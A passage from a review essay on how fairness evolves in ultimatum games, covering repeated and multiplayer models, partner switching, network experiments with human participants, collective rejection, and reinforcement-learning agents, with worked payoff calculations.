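If both players are compliers, they start at 0.5 and stay there, so the Proposer earns 0.5 per round. An unfair Proposer facing a complier Responder earns nothing in the first round, but the Responder then lowers the demand to 0.05, and the Proposer keeps 0.95 in every later round. After two rounds, the unfair Proposer has earned 0.95 and the complier 1. After three rounds, the unfair Proposer is ahead, with 1.9 to the complier's 1.5.

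If h is the high offer, l the low one and δ the chance of another round, the unfair Proposer does better when δ exceeds

(1 − h) / (1 − l).

The threshold here is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which corresponds to an average of 2.1 rounds. Mandal and colleagues found that a population of compliers can resist unfair players only in games that average fewer rounds than this. In longer games, a complying Responder gives in too early. A Responder who always demands 0.5 never gives in, so an unfair Proposer earns nothing. Complying Proposers and fair Responders can therefore resist a joint invasion by unfair Proposers and unfair Responders at any game length.

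That protection is fragile because complying and fair Responders earn the same as long as every Proposer offers 0.5. Complying Responders can therefore become common by chance, and unfair Proposers can then spread in a long game.

Mandal and colleagues also followed populations that began with only unfair players and gained new strategies through rare mutations. They measured fairness as the share of rounds in which the offer and the demand were both 0.5. With 50 Proposers, 50 Responders and fairly strong selection, fairness was higher when games lasted 1.4 rounds on average (δ = 0.3) than when they lasted ten (δ = 0.9). In the longer games, pairs of complying Proposers and complying Responders almost vanished, and unfair Proposers paired with complying Responders became more common. Fairness also fell as populations grew, because chance had less influence.

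The set of strategies available may explain part of this effect. Three of the four strategies in each role start with 0.5, so two players with random strategies both choose it 56% of the time in the first round. In a very long game, they both choose it in only 31% of rounds. Short games would therefore look fairer even if selection had no effect. But Mandal and colleagues report that game length made little difference under the weakest selection they plotted, which is hard to explain if the starting moves were the main cause.

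Allowing offers between 0.05 and 0.5 would probably not help compliers survive in long games. An offer of 0.45 does better than an equal split only if the game lasts more than 11 rounds on average, but a Proposer can still offer 0.05, which does better than an equal split in much shorter games.

The model is also difficult to extend to groups. A Proposer with six Responders faces six demands and must meet the highest to satisfy them all. When an offer fails, a Responder who would have accepted it loses out along with the Proposer, and both must decide whom to hold responsible. Pinheiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty in groups that share a common pot.

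### When players can give a little less

Many models of reciprocity allow only two choices, to cooperate or not. Repetition protects cooperation less well when players can choose any amount in between.

Suppose two players each have 1 unit per round and can give any part of it to the other, who receives double. Each earns 2 per round if both give everything and 1 if neither gives anything. Now suppose one player responds to a shortfall by withholding a fraction s of it. If the partner withholds 0.4, the partner keeps that 0.4 but later loses 2 × 0.4s. The partner therefore gains by withholding whenever s is below one half.

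When everyone in a population gives everything, the value of s has no effect on payoffs, so it can drift below one half. The population then has no defence against players who give less.

A player can exploit generous partners without being an outright defector. For example, a player might give 0.4 plus a fifth of what its partner last gave. It gives more than it received when gifts are small and less when they are large, so it is hard to say whether it is cooperative. Against a generous player with s = 0.3, it ends up earning about 2.17 per round, more than the 2 that generous players earn from each other. Two of these players earn 1.5 each, so they still do fairly well once they are common. But a player who returns only 40% of what it receives earns about 1.7 against them. Players of this third kind can then take over, and the gifts among them shrink to nothing.

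Simulations that allow these ambiguous strategies follow the same sequence and end with little cooperation, whether partners meet for 100 rounds or 1,000. In a model where players can only match, raise or lower each other's gifts, the intermediate step cannot occur and cooperation can last.

Competition between groups can prevent the collapse. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016), players choose how much to contribute based on what others contribute, and their groups sometimes come into conflict. Conditional strategies stabilised cooperation even under strong selection within groups. The strategy that eventually dominated could not be exploited by others, and groups that used it could reach full contribution and outperform other groups.

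The damage from drift looks much the same in both games, but conflict between groups, which makes graded cooperation more robust, is unlikely to protect fair offers in the ultimatum game. Generous groups in that game are no richer than stingy ones, so conflict would favour whichever group rejects fewer offers.

### Leaving a partner

Players who do not remember individual rounds can still respond to bad treatment by leaving. In *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa let links change along with strategies. Each game has one Proposer and two Responders, and the offer passes if at least one Responder accepts. The fair split gives each player a third.

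The Proposer can offer the Responders different amounts, so it can pay one for a vote and offer the other nothing. If both demand 0.3, offers of 0.3 and 0 leave the Proposer with 0.7, while two offers of 0.3 leave it with 0.4. Takesue and colleagues gave each agent a type, a position on a circle, so that agents could consistently favour the same kind of partner. A strategy consists of an offer to the Responder whose type is closer to the Proposer's, an offer to the other Responder, and an acceptance threshold. Agents copy type and strategy together.

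The simulations began with 1,000 agents on a random network with 20 links each. At every step, one of two events took place:

- With probability 1 − w, two linked agents each played as many games as they had links, with random pairs of their neighbours and a random Proposer. One then copied the other, usually the one that had earned more.
- With probability w, a random agent played the same number of games, found the one in which it had earned least, and cut its links to both partners in that game. It then linked to two random agents.

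Partner switching is rare or common relative to imitation, depending on w. During 1,000 imitation events, agents replace about 105 of the network's 10,000 links if w is 0.05 and about 1,330 if w is 0.4. If w is 0.8, they make 8,000 replacements, replacing some links more than once.

When switching was rare, Proposers favoured the Responder of similar type. At w = 0.05 and β = 0.1, cases in which only the favoured Responder accepted were 13.7 times as common as cases in which only the other one did. At w = 0.4, the ratio was 1.8. As switching increased, the two offers moved closer together, but at first Proposers kept as much for themselves as before, and the other Responder's gain came out of the favoured Responder's share. With still more switching, both offers rose until the three players received similar shares. At the highest switching rates, Proposers did slightly worse than Responders,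 especially when selection was weak.

A stingy Proposer loses links, so it plays fewer games and earns a lower total payoff. A Responder that receives almost nothing is likely to count that game as its worst and leave. Because agents choose whom to leave based on their smallest payoff, a Proposer that treats one Responder well and the other badly is at greater risk than one that divides the same total equally. More generous agents had more links, and this correlation was stronger when agents switched partners more often.

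The rule for leaving is crude because an ignored Responder cuts its link to both the Proposer and the favoured Responder, who made no offer. Being favoured therefore has a disadvantage, though Takesue and colleagues did not measure its size.

The same rule limits generosity. When the two offers add up to more than 2/3, the Proposer keeps less than a third, so an agent's worst game is usually one in which it was the Proposer. Responders then have less reason to leave a Proposer, and raising offers further no longer gains the Proposer links. This explains why offers stopped near an equal split, although no agent preferred one.

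At low switching rates, more switching lowered thresholds, because a rejected offer leaves all three players with nothing and makes them likely to cut links from that game. At high rates, thresholds rose steeply along with offers. But agents with high thresholds then had about as many links as others, and thresholds drifted at values below the offers. Takesue and colleagues conclude that switching worked mainly by changing what Proposers offered.

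Several checks support this explanation. Limiting the number of games an agent could play made offers less fair, as expected if generous agents benefit from playing more games. With very frequent switching (w = 0.8), fair offers survived even when agents were limited to fewer than 20 games. When both Responders had to accept, favouritism disappeared because the Proposer needed both votes, but offers to both still became fair only with enough switching.

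Without switching, stronger selection lowered offers and thresholds. Very weak selection raised the offer to the favoured Responder above 0.3, but the offer to the other Responder stayed lower. Weak selection can make two-player offers look fair, but in a group of three it produced favouritism. This is another reason not to judge a group's fairness by its average offer.

Fewer links per agent generally led to fairer behaviour, as in the two-player models, but at w = 0.6 having few links sometimes hindered fairness. Networks with more links also developed larger differences in degree, which benefited generous Proposers.

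### Lasting ties and ties that agents can break

Offers are higher on the rings of Santos and colleagues because agents keep meeting the same partners, whereas in the three-person game they are higher because partners can leave. In both models, low offers reduce the Proposer's payoff, through vetoes on a ring and through the loss of future games when partners can switch.

Responders vote on an offer collectively, but each decides individually whether to leave. If one acceptance is enough, a Responder who objects to an offer cannot block it alone but can still cut the link. Even a Responder who accepts every offer can cut links. Fairness based on leaving therefore does not need the strict thresholds that fairness based on vetoes requires. It also does not need much overlap between groups. Agents in the three-person game start on a random network and replace lost partners with random ones.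 If they played with all their neighbours at once, the structural power of the starting network would be only about 0.06.

This suggests that offers on a ring might fall when agents can occasionally switch partners, and rise again only when switching is frequent enough for stingy Proposers to lose many games. Agents who replace neighbours with random partners would reduce the overlap between groups, and agents who reject offers would risk losing their own links. In the three-person game, infrequent switching did lower thresholds. No one appears to have simulated this on a ring. A simulation would also need to vary how agents find new partners, since linking to a neighbour's neighbour would preserve more overlap than linking to a stranger.

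Favouritism is a further reason to combine the models. In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, all Responders in a group receive the same share, so a Proposer cannot make offers only to those whose votes it needs. Suppose three of six Responders must accept and each demands 0.1. The Proposer must offer 0.6 in total, but would need only 0.3 if it could choose who receives a share. On a ring, it could give shares to the same allies in most of its groups, and they would have little reason to vote against it. The overlap between groups might then help a fixed majority exclude everyone else, unless the excluded agents can leave or the voting rule requires their votes.

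Memory could change this again, because an excluded Responder might vote against the Proposer's later offers to others. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* combines conditional behaviour with spatial structure, but its agents decide whether to contribute to a pot rather than whether to accept an offer. Mandal and colleagues leave networks to future work. *Repeated interaction and its impact on cooperation and surplus allocation* (Di Guida, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with groups of four that combined repeated play with the chance to influence who belongs to the group. All four members had to cooperate to produce a surplus, but only two could decide how to divide it.

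## Experiments with people on networks

Simulated agents copy better-paid neighbours because they are programmed to. People may decide differently, so a network that makes agents fairer may not make people fairer. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025), Xiao Han and colleagues studied how people respond to demanding partners, first when partners changed every round and then when they stayed the same.

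### Strict Responders with changing and with fixed partners

The experiment had 384 students in eight groups of 48. Half of each group were Proposers and half were Responders, and they kept these roles for 60 rounds. In every round, each Proposer chose one offer out of 100 points for all their partners, and each Responder chose one acceptance threshold. People still played in pairs, so each Responder decided only on their own deals. Each player's score was the average over their deals, so having more partners did not automatically raise it.

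In six of the eight groups, everyone met four random partners in each of the first 30 rounds. The researchers then labeled the six Responders with the highest thresholds in each group "leaders". Leaders demanded about 40 points on average and other Responders about 20. For the last 30 rounds, everyone had fixed partners on a network that linked Proposers only to Responders.

The leaders stayed strict throughout. With changing partners, they earned less than other Responders, but with fixed partners they earned more.

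When partners change, a Responder meets each of the 24 Proposers about five times in 30 rounds. On a network where everyone has four partners, the Responder meets the same four Proposers 30 times each. The Responder takes part in 120 deals either way, but on the network all of their rejections fall on four people. If a Proposer raises their offer after a rejection, the Responder who rejected them gets the higher offer, whereas with changing partners it mostly goes to someone else. Overlapping groups are supposed to concentrate rejections in the same way within a single round.

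Strict Responders still earn less at first. Suppose four fixed Proposers offer 20 and a Responder demands 40. Over 30 rounds, the Proposers must give in within 15 for the Responder to earn more than by accepting 20. The researchers illustrate a typical case in which Proposers around a leader raised their offers gradually over about 15 rounds. The published comparison of earnings covers only the last ten rounds of each stage, so it leaves out most of what leaders lost while they waited.

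The design has two other weaknesses. First, choosing the Responders with the highest thresholds in the first stage also selects people who rejected many offers, so their low earnings in that stage partly result from how they were chosen. This selection effect cannot explain why they earned more later. Second, every group played with fixed partners last, and none continued with changing partners to round 60, so experience may account for some of the change.

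Other Responders benefited too, because a Proposer who raised an offer to satisfy a leader had to raise it for everyone. These Responders at first relied on the leaders to bear the cost of rejecting offers. In the illustrated case, they raised their own thresholds only after offers had gone up, when doing so cost them little. If Proposers had been able to make different offers to different partners, they could have satisfied the leader alone, much as Proposers in Takesue and colleagues' three-person game favoured one Responder.

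### Strict Responders on hubs

The researchers also varied where the leaders sat on the fixed network. Every Proposer had four partners in all three versions.

| Treatment | Partners per Responder | Position of the six leaders | Share of all links that lead to a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | Random | 1/4 |
| Peripheral | 3 or 7 | Among the 18 Responders with 3 partners | 3/16 |
| Central | 3 or 7 | The 6 Responders with 7 partners | 7/16 |

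With leaders on the hubs, the mean offer in the last ten rounds was 47.9, close to an equal split. Thresholds were also highest in this treatment, where more deals succeeded and Proposers and Responders earned more similar amounts.

A simplified version of the researchers' model explains why leaders' positions might matter. A higher offer earns a Proposer more under the same condition as with one strict Responder in overlapping groups, except that the share of leaders among the Proposer's partners replaces structural power. If leaders demand 40 and other Responders accept 20, offering 40 earns more than offering 20 when this share is above 1/4. On average, the share is above 1/4 in the central treatment, below it in the peripheral treatment, and exactly 1/4 in the random treatment.

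The experimental results only partly match the model. The model favours low offers most clearly in the peripheral treatment, and this placement also ranked lowest in the researchers' simulations on larger networks. But participants' offers and thresholds were lowest in the random treatment. The researchers take this as a sign that unequal numbers of partners help fairness even when leaders are not on the hubs. Each treatment had only two groups of 48, so the difference could also reflect who happened to be in them.

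The other two groups had fixed partners from the start. They played 30 rounds on a regular network and then moved to the network with leaders on the hubs.

| Average over 30 rounds | Regular network | Leaders on hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard deviation of offers | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance threshold | 33.5 | 40.5 |
| Points earned per deal by both players together | 88.4 | 92.2 |

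Offers on the regular network averaged 46.9 in the last ten rounds and were hardly rising by then, so experience alone probably does not explain the later increase. But they were already so close to 50 that the hubs could raise them very little. The clearest change is that nearly all Proposers now made similar offers.

Further simulations suggest that hubs matter mainly when people have few partners. The researchers gave simulated Responders thresholds drawn from data on 88,595 people and let each Proposer make the most profitable offer to his or her partners. On networks of 1,000 people with about four partners each, the average offer was 34.0 with the strictest Responders at the edge, 40.9 with random placement and 43.5 with the strictest on the hubs. On networks of 100,000 people with about 126 partners each, the average offer was 49.6 with random placement and 49.9 with the strictest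 on the hubs.

The distribution of thresholds explains this. In these data, 24% of Responders demand 50 and another 24% demand 40. A Proposer facing a cross-section of these Responders would earn 50 on average by offering 50, but only 45.6 by offering 40, because 24% would refuse. When Proposers have four partners each, many by chance have no partner who demands half, so they can safely offer less. Hubs reduce the number of such Proposers.

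In the laboratory, the researchers chose leaders who were already strict. *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation* describes experiments that instead tried to change how central people behave by giving them oxytocin, a neuropeptide thought to increase trust. This significantly raised fairness and cooperation across the whole network compared with a placebo.

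### Best response and imitation

Proposers in the 2025 experiment saw their partners' latest thresholds, listed from highest to lowest without names. Game theorists call it a myopic best response when a Proposer treats these thresholds as fixed and picks the most profitable offer.

Suppose a Proposer's four partners demand at least 10, 20, 30 and 45 points. The best offer equals one of these amounts, because anything in between gives away points without getting another partner to accept.

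| Offer | Partners who accept | Proposer's average points per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 52.5 |
| 45 | 4 | 55 |

The Proposer should therefore satisfy even the strictest partner. But if that partner demanded 50, the Proposer would do better to offer 30 and accept the rejection. The highest demand worth meeting is 47.5.

More than 90% of Proposers on the fixed networks made offers close to their best response. This figure depends on how close an offer must be to count. In the earlier experiment described below, about 55% of Proposers' offers on fixed networks matched the best response exactly in the last 30 rounds. Counting near matches can also include people who like to offer about half, since a strict partner often makes that the most profitable offer.

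An imitator would behave differently. Suppose another Proposer has four lenient partners, offers them 15 and earns 85 per deal. Someone who copied this offer in the example above would get one acceptance out of four and earn 21.25 on average. Imitators may copy an offer that their own Responders reject, whereas best response adjusts the offer to those Responders.

This matters for the blocking argument because, unlike strict agents in the simulations, people who stay strict for their own reasons do not need anyone to copy them. Their partners raise offers because they earn more by doing so, even if the strict Responder earns less than everyone else at the time.

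However, Proposers in the experiment could not imitate each other, because their neighbours were all Responders and they never saw another Proposer's offer or earnings. Their behaviour shows that people can find a profitable offer from the information they had, but not that they would ignore a successful neighbour. Hardly any Responders accepted every offer, as myopic best response would require.

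Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015), in *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, found that Proposers offered more after a rejection, even though their beliefs about the lowest offer Responders would accept did not change.

### Communities with different offers

Han, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of communities and diversity in social networks*, compared fixed and changing partners in separate groups, which avoids order effects. Each of the four groups had 25 Proposers and 25 Responders, who played at least 60 rounds. Two groups had fixed networks. In the other two, people had the same numbers of partners but met new ones every round.

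| Number of partners | Partners | Mean offer | Standard deviation between Proposers | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fixed | 44.9 | 5.9 | 36.4 |
| 4 | Changing | 40.3 | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| 2 to 6 | Fixed | 38.9 | 8.3 | 32.8 |
| 2 to 6 | Changing | 40.7 | 2.3 | 31.5 |

The average offer was higher with fixed partners than with changing partners in one comparison and slightly lower in the other. In both, keeping partners fixed made Proposers' offers more than three times as spread out. By round 60, each fixed network had four communities, each made up of neighbouring Proposers who made similar offers, while offers had become similar throughout the groups with changing partners.

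In one community, four Proposers shared a Responder. The Responder's threshold was low in round 16, and all four Proposers made deals. By round 29 the Responder had raised the threshold and rejected all four offers. Three of the Proposers had raised their offers enough to meet it by round 32, and the fourth did so a round later. Neighbouring Proposers share many Responders, so they tend to arrive at similar offers without seeing one another.

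Han and colleagues checked whether the fixed groups simply contained more varied Responders by swapping the recorded thresholds of Responders between fixed and changing groups and recalculating the best offers. These offers still varied more on the fixed networks. Simulations on networks with hubs showed the same pattern. With 1,000 people and an average of four partners each, the mean offer was about 40.9 whether partners were fixed or changing, but the standard deviation was 5.8 with fixed partners and 2.2 with changing ones.

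The example with leaders who demand 40 helps explain why the average need not rise. If a quarter of Responders are leaders, a quarter of a typical Proposer's deals are with leaders, whether or not partners change. A fixed network spreads these deals unevenly, so some Proposers always face two leaders and should offer more, while others face none and should offer less. Strict Responders therefore gain from fixed partners, but the population may not become fairer.

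Offers were higher on the regular network than on the random one, which is what structural power would produce if neighbouring Proposers shared more Responders on the regular network. But the researchers tested only one group on each network, and the Responders on the regular network also demanded more.

### When everyone plays both roles

In *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* (2018), 321 students played both proposer and responder, as agents do in most evolutionary models. Each student had four partners and chose an offer and an acceptance threshold in every round. Students in nine groups had fixed places on a ring, while those in two other groups met new partners each round.

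Offers began near 50 in both versions and then fell, but they fell more slowly on the ring. Over all 70 rounds, they averaged 22.8 with fixed partners and 17.8 with changing ones. The table compares later rounds with the 2017 experiment, in which each person had only one role.

| Roles per person | Partners | Mean offer | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Fixed | 19.2 | 9.9 |
| Two | Changing | 13.0 | 4.5 |
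| One | Fixed | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| One | Changing | 41.8 | 33.7 |

Keeping the same partners raised offers by about six points when people both proposed and responded, but having both roles lowered offers by more than 20 points. One possible reason is that people who only respond can earn more only by getting Proposers to offer more. People who also propose can earn more by offering less, so they have less reason to risk rejecting an offer.

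The network effect went in the same direction as in the evolutionary models, but the thresholds differed. Wedgwood's agents on a similar ring demanded nearly as much as they offered, whereas these students demanded only about half as much. The most popular strategies were to offer 10 or 20 and accept anything.

The researchers attribute this to how people choose their thresholds. High thresholds can spread among imitators because a player who rejects an offer also hurts the neighbours, but people who care about their own earnings have no reason to adopt one.

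This time, participants saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, so they could imitate them. In the second half of the experiment, about 40% of offers on the ring still matched the best response exactly, and many others were one to five points higher. Trial-and-error learning can produce such offers, and a simulation in which Proposers learned this way fitted the data well.

Fixed partners may have raised thresholds slightly by making it safer to demand more. A Responder whose neighbours have offered at least 15 for several rounds can demand 15 at little risk, but with new partners each round, the next offer might be 10. The share of Responders who accepted practically anything fell over time on the ring, while it stayed constant with changing partners. People who only want to earn more can therefore become somewhat stricter.

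The size of the effect on offers is uncertain. Two of the nine groups on the ring had 30 seconds for each decision instead of 45, and they made higher offers, which the researchers attribute to time pressure. Both groups with changing partners had 45 seconds, so the time limit may account for part of the difference in offers. It is less likely to explain the difference in thresholds, because thresholds were similar in all the groups on the ring.

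### Responders who act together

None of these network experiments had a group vote. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) studied collective rejection directly in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, with 256 students in fixed groups of one Proposer and three Responders. Each group had 100 points to divide in each of 20 rounds. From the second round, the Proposer chose the division and could keep up to 70 points, while the Responders shared the rest equally. An equal division among all four players required offering the Responders 75 points in total.

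From the third round, each Responder could put up to 10 points into a common pot to try to take away the Proposer's share. A larger pot made success more likely, up to 95%. In the easy version, one person's contribution could be enough, while in the hard version all three had to contribute nearly 10 points each to have a good chance. In a fourth version, Responders had no such option.

| Collective rejection | Groups | Mean offer | Successful rejections per group | Proposer's share relative to one Responder's |
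|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 16 | 51.2 | 0 | 2.9 times |
| Hard | 16 | 52.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 times |
| Medium | 12 | 62.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 times |
| Easy | 20 | 65.8 | 6.0 | 1.6 times |

Proposers reacted to the threat before anyone had carried it out. In the second round, when nobody knew about the pot, offers did not differ significantly between versions. In the third, just after learning the rule, Proposers offered an average of 67 in the easy version and 49 in the impossible one. Unlike in Azar and colleagues' experiment, later rejections had no detectable effect on offers, possibly because Proposers had already allowed for the risk.

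Responders tried to reject offers in 26% to 28% of their decisions in every version. But offers were lower in the hard version, so Responders were less strict there. When Proposers offered 30 to 40 points, Responders tried to reject 54% of the time in the easy version and 40% in the hard one. In the hard version, they also came to tolerate lower offers as the game went on.

These results support the idea that Proposers offer more when a few Responders can block them. Stricter acceptance rules also raised offers in Santos and colleagues' online experiment, but by less. The effect Gordon and Puurtinen found may differ in size when Responders vote, because their Responders kept their shares after a rejection. In the easy version, those who tried to reject paid 3.8 points on average, whereas each would have lost about 22 by voting down an average offer.

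Di Guida and colleagues tested whether groups become fairer when they can stay together. Their 400 participants played in groups of two distributors and two receivers. Each distributor had 10 units per round to divide between herself and the receivers, so giving away 5 would make everyone equal. When nobody could refuse to take part, distributors gave 2.0 units on average. When any of the four could refuse, and a refusal left the whole group with nothing for that round, distributors gave 3.6 if groups changed every round and 3.8 if a group stayed together until someone refused.

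The power to refuse had a large effect, but keeping the same partners made no significant difference to the average. Stingy distributors had little to gain from new partners, because everyone saw what a distributor had given in the last three rounds. As in the 2017 experiment, lasting ties widened the differences between people. Distributors who belonged to at most four groups gave about 1.5 units more than those who went through at least nine, and also earned more.

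### The missing test of overlap

In the structural power argument, a strict Responder gains influence by taking part in more of a Proposer's decisions. The 2025 experiment tests a version of this over time by comparing changing and fixed partners. When everyone has four partners, a given Responder takes part in 1/24 of a Proposer's deals if partners change and in 1/4 if they are fixed. But as on the networks of Santos and colleagues, people who meet the same partners more often also have fewer partners overall, here 4 instead of 24.

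The hub treatment tests the effect of reaching more Proposers without having more influence over any one of them. A leader with seven partners still takes part in only a quarter of each partner's deals.

In Gordon and Puurtinen's groups, Responders act collectively, but each person belongs to only one group, so everyone's structural power over everyone else is 1 in all four versions. Only the ease of rejection varies. The experiments also cannot show that strict thresholds spread by imitation, as they must in the simulations. Where other Responders became stricter, they seem to have reacted to better offers.

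As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied how much groups overlap while people play a multiplayer ultimatum game. An experiment could do this by having each Proposer make the same offer to five groups of three Responders, where a group accepts only if all three members do. One Responder would belong to four of the groups, and eleven others would belong to one group each. Researchers could identify strict Responders beforehand, as in the 2025 experiment, and include exactly one among the twelve. That person would be in four groups in one condition and in only one group in the other.

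If the strict Responder demands 40 and the rest accept 20, an offer of 40 earns the Proposer 60 per group. An offer of 20 earns an average of 64 per group when the strict Responder belongs to one group, but only 16 when the strict Responder belongs to four. In both cases the Proposer has twelve partners and the groups overlap in the same way, so a difference in offers would have to come from the strict Responder's power over the Proposer.

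## Agents that learn from their own payoffs

In the network experiments, Proposers raised their offers when rejections cost them money, so strict Responders could influence offers without anyone copying them. Simulated agents can learn in the same way, by repeating choices that earned them high payoffs instead of copying richer neighbours. If such agents also made fairer offers when their groups overlapped, copying could not be the reason. No published simulation appears to combine learning agents, group votes and a network, so the evidence comes from models that combine learning with either votes or a network.

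### Learning in randomly formed groups

In their 2016 study of the multiplayer game, Santos and colleagues used a learning rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev had proposed in 1995. Each agent keeps a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. It picks a strategy with probability proportional to its propensity, then adds the resulting payoff to that strategy's propensity.

An agent that chooses only between offering 0.2 and 0.6, with a propensity of 1 for each, is equally likely to make either offer. If it offers 0.6 and the group accepts, it earns 0.4, the propensity for that offer rises to 1.4, and the chance of repeating it rises to 1.4/2.4, or 58%. If it then offers 0.2 and the group refuses, it earns nothing and both propensities stay the same. A failed offer therefore becomes rarer only as other offers succeed. Learning also slows with experience. Once the propensities add up to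 100, earning 0.4 changes the probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

Santos and colleagues drew groups at random from a population of 50 learners. Stricter acceptance rules led to higher offers, as they do among imitators. This held whether agents updated their strategies all at once or one at a time. It also held when agents started with a bias towards some strategies, when the payoff was divided differently within a group, and for a wide range of error and forgetting rates.

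Acceptance thresholds rose with group size and approached 0.5. Santos and colleagues explain that larger groups split an offer among more Responders, so each gains less from learning to accept it. An offer of 0.6 adds 0.6 to a lone Responder's propensity but only 0.026 to that of each Responder in a group of 24. Agents that choose at random also have an average threshold of 0.5, so thresholds near 0.5 may mean that Responders have learned very little rather than that they insist on a fair share. Proposers would still have to adapt to these thresholds, and the fair split is the most profitable offer when thresholds are random and everyone must accept.

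Because the population is so small, group size also affects how often the same agents meet. A given Responder belongs to 12% of a Proposer's groups when groups have seven members and 47% when they have 24, which is nearly the structural power of a ring. The study does not separate this effect from the other effects of group size.

### Q-learning with one partner

Agents that use the Roth-Erev rule credit a strategy only with what it earns immediately. A Responder who refuses a low offer to get a better one later needs to look further ahead. Q-learning makes this possible. Each agent has a table with a value for every action in every situation, and usually takes the action with the highest value. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

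new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ determines how much future payoffs count. In an example with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a Proposer offers half, the Responder accepts, and the Proposer earns 0.5. If the old value of this action was 4 and the best value in the next situation is 5, the new value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.1. If the Proposer keeps earning 0.5 every round, the value settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

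*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to two players who always play each other. Each player offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 as Proposer and sets a threshold from the same three values as Responder, with a separate table for each role. The situation is the offer and threshold in the previous round. Players choose at random 1% of the time.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, most pairs settled on offering and demanding half, and the rest on 0.3. Zheng and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, which takes about 60,000 rounds, the players abandon combinations that fail, as well as offers of 0.8, which leave the Proposer with little. After that, a Responder who has been accepting 0.3 may try demanding 0.5. Either the Proposer gives in and the pair settles on an equal split, or the Responder goes back to accepting 0.3.

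How long a Responder can profitably hold out depends on the low offer. Accepting 0.3 forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, while receiving 0.5 forever is worth 5. Each round without a deal reduces the value of the future equal split by a tenth, so it is worth 3.3 after four rounds but less than 3 after five. The same calculation for other low offers fits the simulations well. The middle figure in the last column comes from a later paper by some of the same researchers, discussed below.

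| Low offer | Value of accepting it for ever | Rounds a Responder can hold out and still gain | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15 | Almost always an equal split |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | About 85% of choices are 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 0 | Equal splits and low offers about equally common |

Early rounds decide the outcome because a Proposer who has long kept 0.7 is slow to change. Such a Proposer values the low offer at 7 and an equal split at 5. The first refusal lowers the value of the low offer only to 6.75, and it takes about 16 refusals in the same situation before the equal split looks better. A Responder who gains from refusing only if the Proposer gives in within four rounds will not hold out that long. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that occasional random choices rarely changed preferences once they had formed.

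Fairness disappeared when players were short-sighted (γ = 0.1), because Responders had no reason to give up an immediate payoff. It was unstable when players quickly forgot past experience (α = 0.9).

Zheng and colleagues conclude that players' own long-term interests are enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as population structure. But their players meet the same partner for millions of rounds, which is a strong condition. A Responder who refuses an offer will benefit from any better offers that partner makes later. The result is therefore closer to those from the repeated games discussed earlier than to those from one-off games on a network.

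### Players who also value equality

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a concern for equality, which the models so far lack. It uses the two-player model, but with fixed roles. Each player has one table for payoffs and another for a fairness reward r, which both players receive whenever they earn the same amount. Players choose actions by a weighted sum of the two tables, with weight ω on fairness and 1 − ω on payoffs.

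As the weight on fairness (ω) rose, Proposers more consistently offered half, but Responders' thresholds did not rise steadily. With r = 0.2, Responders mostly demanded 0.5 at ω = 0.2, more often demanded only 0.3 at ω = 0.5, and mostly demanded 0.5 again at ω = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the Responders in the middle range forgiving because they accept an occasional low offer from a Proposer who is otherwise fair.

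This forgiveness should end at ω = 0.6. When Proposers almost always offer half, a threshold matters only in the rare rounds when a random choice produces an offer of 0.3. Accepting that offer gives the Responder 0.3 and no fairness reward. Refusing it leaves both players with nothing, and because those payoffs are equal, the Responder receives the fairness reward of 0.2. Accepting is therefore better if 0.3(1 − ω) > 0.2ω, which means ω < 0.6. The simulations fit this calculation, with Responders forgiving at ω = 0.5 and strict at ω = 0.8. When ω was close to 1, all three thresholds became about equally common, since refusing even an equal split still produces equal payoffs.

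Thresholds can therefore fall without making the division less fair if Proposers have their own reasons to offer half. Among imitators, however, falling thresholds allow stingy Proposers to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a Proposer who cared only about money and saw only its own previous offer, not the Responder's threshold. If the Responder also cared only about money, both players settled on 0.3 instead of the fair outcome of the original model. If the Responder put enough weight on fairness, both settled on 0.5. Fairness between purely self-interested players therefore depended on what the Proposer could see, whereas a Responder who valued equality could raise offers even when the Proposer couldn't see the threshold. This resembles the experiments with people, in which some Responders stayed strict even when it cost them money.

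Agents would need even more information to learn in groups. With one Proposer, six Responders and three options each, the previous round could have ended in 3⁷ = 2,187 situations instead of nine. A learner would have to experience most of them many times or rely on a summary, such as the number of acceptances.

### Learners on networks

Zheng and colleagues extended their model to a ring of 50 players with two neighbours each. Over 80% of choices were fair in the long run, much as in isolated pairs. This is little evidence about the effect of networks, because each player had separate tables for each neighbour. Play with one neighbour could not influence play with the other, so the ring was in effect a collection of independent two-player games.

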